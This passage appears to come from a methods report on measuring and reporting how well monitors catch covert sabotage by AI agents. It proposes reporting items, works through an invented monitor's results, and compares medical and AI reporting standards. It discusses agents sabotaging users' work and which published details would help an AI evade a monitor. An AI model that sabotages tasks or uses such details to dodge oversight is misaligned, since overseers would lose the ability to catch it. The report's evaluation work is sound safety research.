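A report should give a confidence interval for every detection rate. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that answers 87 correctly may be no better.

The usual formula for a confidence interval assumes independent runs. If the 200 sabotage runs came from 40 tasks with five runs each, the monitor would often succeed or fail on all five runs of a task. With a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same task, the 200 runs carry as much information as 200 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 67 independent ones, and the interval around 45% widens from 38–52% to 34–57%.

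Developers should also state how many prompts, models, thresholds and hit windows they tried, since the best of several attempts tends to look better than it is. The report should identify the version they finally tested, including its prompt and reasoning effort.

### A filled-in report

The table applies the nine items to the invented monitor. The entries beyond those already given are also invented.

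| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event and onset | Sabotage is a covert action that damages the user's work or safeguards. The onset is the first such action. Two people agreed on the exact step in 168 of 200 runs. |
| Hit rule | Strict: the first alert comes at the onset or up to three steps later. Lenient: any alert in the run. |
| Scoring unit | One run of about 50 steps, for both sabotage and clean runs |
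| Strict detection rate | 90 of 200, or 45% (95% interval 38–52%); 41–48% with the earliest and latest plausible onsets |
| Lenient detection rate | 184 of 200, or 92% (87–95%) |
| Remaining sabotage runs | 60 with a first alert before the onset, 34 with a late one, 16 with none |
| False-alarm rate | 400 of 2,000, or 20% (18–22%) |
| Threshold | Set to flag 20% of 500 other clean runs, then locked |
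| Alert rate | 0.6% of steps in clean runs |
| Chance hit rate | Strict 2%, lenient 20%; corrected scores 0.44 and 0.90 |
| Flagged runs with a timely, correct alert | 2.2% at a prevalence of 1%, 0.22% at 0.1%, 0.02% at 0.01% |
| Workload | 20,072 alerts a week from 100,000 runs at a prevalence of 0.1%, or 84 full-time reviewers at ten minutes each |
| Timely detection by source | Instructed sabotage 72 of 140, red-team attacks 14 of 40, natural sabotage 4 of 20 |
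| Exclusions | 12 disputed runs, 3 with a timely alert; including them could move the strict rate to between 43% and 46% |
| Comparator | Keyword search at the same 20% false-alarm rate: 38 of 200 in time, or 19% (14–25%) |
| Configurations | Eight prompts compared on 300 other runs; only the best one used in this test |

The breakdown by source matters more than any other row. The monitor catches 51% of instructed sabotage in time but only 20% of natural sabotage. If real sabotage resembles the natural cases, the share of flagged runs with a timely, correct alert falls from 0.2% to 0.1%.

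### Medical reporting standards

Medical researchers already use checklists for reports of this kind. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) extends STARD 2015 to diagnostic tests that use AI. *Defining a Multi-Omic, AI-Enabled Stool Screening Paradigm for Colorectal Cancer* summarises STARD 2015 as covering the definitions of the test and the reference standard, the timing, and the flow of patients through the study. For an AI monitor, the test is the monitor at its threshold, and the reference standard is the procedure for deciding which runs contain sabotage. A flow diagram would show how many runs the developer excluded at each stage.

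Sepsis alarms predict an event, so a guideline for clinical prediction models fits them better. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) sets out 27 reporting items for studies of these models. The items were developed through two survey rounds, with about 200 experts each, and a consensus meeting. Researchers must define the outcome and the time horizon, justify the sample size, explain omitted data, and report confidence intervals and the number of events in each analysis. Counts like these revealed that the published six-hour detection rate for Epic's model left out sepsis cases.

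TRIPOD+AI's item on how researchers chose their thresholds applies only to studies that develop a model, so a study that tests an existing alarm can leave it out. No item covers the chance hit rate, precision at other prevalences, or whether hits and false alarms are counted in the same unit. Collins and colleagues also stress that their checklist covers reporting and doesn't prescribe how to evaluate a model. A study could therefore comply with every item and still use a hit rule that random alerts would satisfy.

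Their shorter checklist for abstracts is also useful for AI developers, who often publish a detection rate in a single sentence. It includes the number of events, the time horizon and confidence intervals. For the invented monitor, the sentence could be "The monitor raised a timely alert in 90 of 200 sabotage runs (45%, interval 38–52%) and flagged 400 of 2,000 clean runs (20%)."

### Standards for AI evaluations

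Most reporting standards for AI from 2025 and 2026 cover tests of what a model can do. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, wrote theirs for tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) covers automatically scored tests. The network has ten members, including the US, the UK and the EU. The table compares both with TRIPOD+AI:

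| Proposed item | TRIPOD+AI | STREAM | International Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event definition and labelling | Yes | Partly: scoring method and agreement between graders | Partly: what the test measures, with automatic scores checked by people |
| Onset and hit window | Partly: time horizon | No | No |
| One unit for hits and false alarms | No | No | No |
| Threshold set on separate data | Partly: for new models | No | Yes, for all settings |
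| Alert rate and chance hit rate | No | No | No |
| Precision at stated prevalences, workload | No | No | No |
| Positives by source, exclusions | Yes | Partly: number and type of items | Partly: coverage and how items were split |
| Simple comparator | Only if the study compares models | Yes, but not at a fixed false-alarm rate | Depends on the purpose |
| Confidence intervals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
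| Configurations tried | Partly: tuning of new models | Partly: number of runs and alternative conditions | Yes, including discarded ones |

The missing items are mostly specific to alarms, which is understandable because a model answering exam questions has no onset to detect and raises no false alarms. The International Network explicitly excludes tests of safeguards and agents, although it expects many of its practices to apply to agents. Gao's eight-field contract fills several of the gaps, including the scoring unit, the comparator and the threshold, but Gao presents it as a way to define what a result means, not as a reporting checklist.

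A developer who only needs to choose among a few prompts should keep most of the rare positives for the final test. One of the network's rules of thumb is to use 70–80% of test items for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation, though the network adds that the absolute numbers matter more. That split would suit monitors badly because it would leave too few positives to estimate the detection rate precisely. If a developer kept only 60 of the 200 sabotage runs for the final test and the monitor caught 27 in time, the interval would be 33–58%.

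Publishing a standard also doesn't mean developers will follow it. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. At least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Where a developer and an outside group both reported results on the same test, the outside groups supplied 16.6% of these settings and the developers supplied none.

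Academic papers have similar gaps. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) found that only 21.2% of full-text articles on reasoning models stated whether reasoning was switched on. It proposes VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist for model versions and settings. Reuel and colleagues think filling in forms by hand is part of the problem, and extract most of their fields from existing records. A developer could also automate most of a monitor's report, because software can calculate most rows of the filled-in report from a log of alerts and labels.

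### The cost of labels and small samples

Labelling onsets takes time, but only runs with an event need an onset label. If two people each spent 15 minutes on each of the 200 sabotage runs, the labelling would take 100 hours in total. Reviewing one week of the invented monitor's alerts would take more than 3,300 hours.

A language model can do part of the labelling, as it did for De Negri and colleagues. Across their three models, human reviewers confirmed 97% to 99% of the loops it had labelled but kept only 74% to 92% of its onsets. Reviewers should therefore spend most of their time checking onsets. In tests where the agent has a known side task, a program can sometimes record the onset, for example by logging when the agent first changes a protected file.

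Small samples are hard to avoid because natural sabotage is rare, but they can still be informative if reported with an interval. The invented monitor caught 4 of 20 natural cases in time, which gives an interval of 8–42%, compared with 43–60% for instructed sabotage. These intervals don't overlap, so even 20 natural cases show that the results on instructed sabotage probably overstate how well the monitor catches natural sabotage. A developer with only three natural cases should describe each one instead of calculating a percentage.

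### Details that could help an attacker

Some of the proposed items could help people or AI systems evade a monitor. An attacker would benefit from knowing the monitor's prompt, its exact threshold and examples of sabotage it missed. The breakdown by source is also sensitive if it reveals a type of attack that usually succeeds. Published transcripts could end up in the training data of later models.

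These risks don't justify withholding the hit rule, the scoring unit or the total counts. Knowing that a developer counts an alert as timely up to three steps after the onset doesn't help an agent avoid the alert. ISED distinguishes three audiences for a test's details: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the system's developers. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers give sensitive details to an independent third party and include that party's statement in the public report. For a monitor, the third party could check the breakdown by source and state whether any category falls far below the published average.

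What evaluators should share is still unsettled, and the UK AI Security Institute lists it among its open questions. Developers will be tempted to call embarrassing results sensitive. A third party that sees the full results can object publicly only if its agreement with the developer allows it.

### Strict and lenient results side by side

The strict rule can understate a useful monitor's performance. The invented monitor raised an alert before the onset in 60 of 200 sabotage runs (30%), but it raised an alert at any point in only 20% of clean runs. If the sabotage runs looked like clean runs until the onset, false alarms could explain at most 40 of the 60 early alerts. Correcting for chance then gives a real early warning in at least (0.30 − 0.20) ÷ (1 − 0.20) = 12.5% of the sabotage runs, which the 45% figure leaves out.

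The strict rate is also too low if people dismiss early alerts and let the agent continue. The monitor may have raised a second, timely alert in some of those 60 runs, so it caught between 45% and 75% of the sabotage in time. A developer can find the true figure by recording every alert instead of only the first.

Publishing both rates solves most of this problem. The lenient rate gives an upper limit, and a large gap between the two tells readers that timing matters. But the developer should also state which rate applies to the way the monitor is used:

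- For live blocking, an alert should count if it stops the sabotage before serious harm, and every interrupted clean run should count as a false alarm. If the first alert ends the run, the 60 early alerts prevent harm as well, which raises the share of sabotage prevented to 75%. The price is that 20% of clean runs also end early.
- For later review, an alert anywhere in the run can count, but only if the reviewer then finds the sabotage. If reviewers recognised it in 70% of the 184 flagged runs, the detection rate would be 64%. The relevant delay is the time between the sabotage and the review, in hours or days.

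### New ways to game the score

Any fixed rule gives people an incentive to optimize for it. ISED warns that overly rigid reporting could encourage gaming. Several of the metrics that replaced point adjustment failed when Lyu reported the best of many random attempts.

Even the strict rule in the filled-in report can inflate the detection rate if sabotage begins at predictable steps. Suppose that in every test run it is equally likely to begin at any step from 25 to 35. A useless monitor that raises one alert at step 30 of every run would catch the sabotage in time whenever it began between steps 27 and 30. That is 4 of 11 cases, or 36%, not far below the invented monitor's 45%. Its false-alarm rate of 100% would show that it is useless, but a real monitor could gain a smaller advantage by staying silent until step 25. Test designers can prevent this by varying the onset much more widely.

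Before adopting a success criterion, developers should apply it to monitors with no skill, including one that fires at random and one that always fires at the same step. If any of these monitors scores well, the criterion needs to change. Lyu has published software that runs this test on twelve metrics used in anomaly detection.

Developers can also publish a file with one row per run, listing the run's length, whether it contained sabotage, the step at which any sabotage began, and the step of every alert. For the invented monitor, the file would have 2,200 rows and contain no prompts or transcripts. Readers could then apply a different hit rule to the same alerts.
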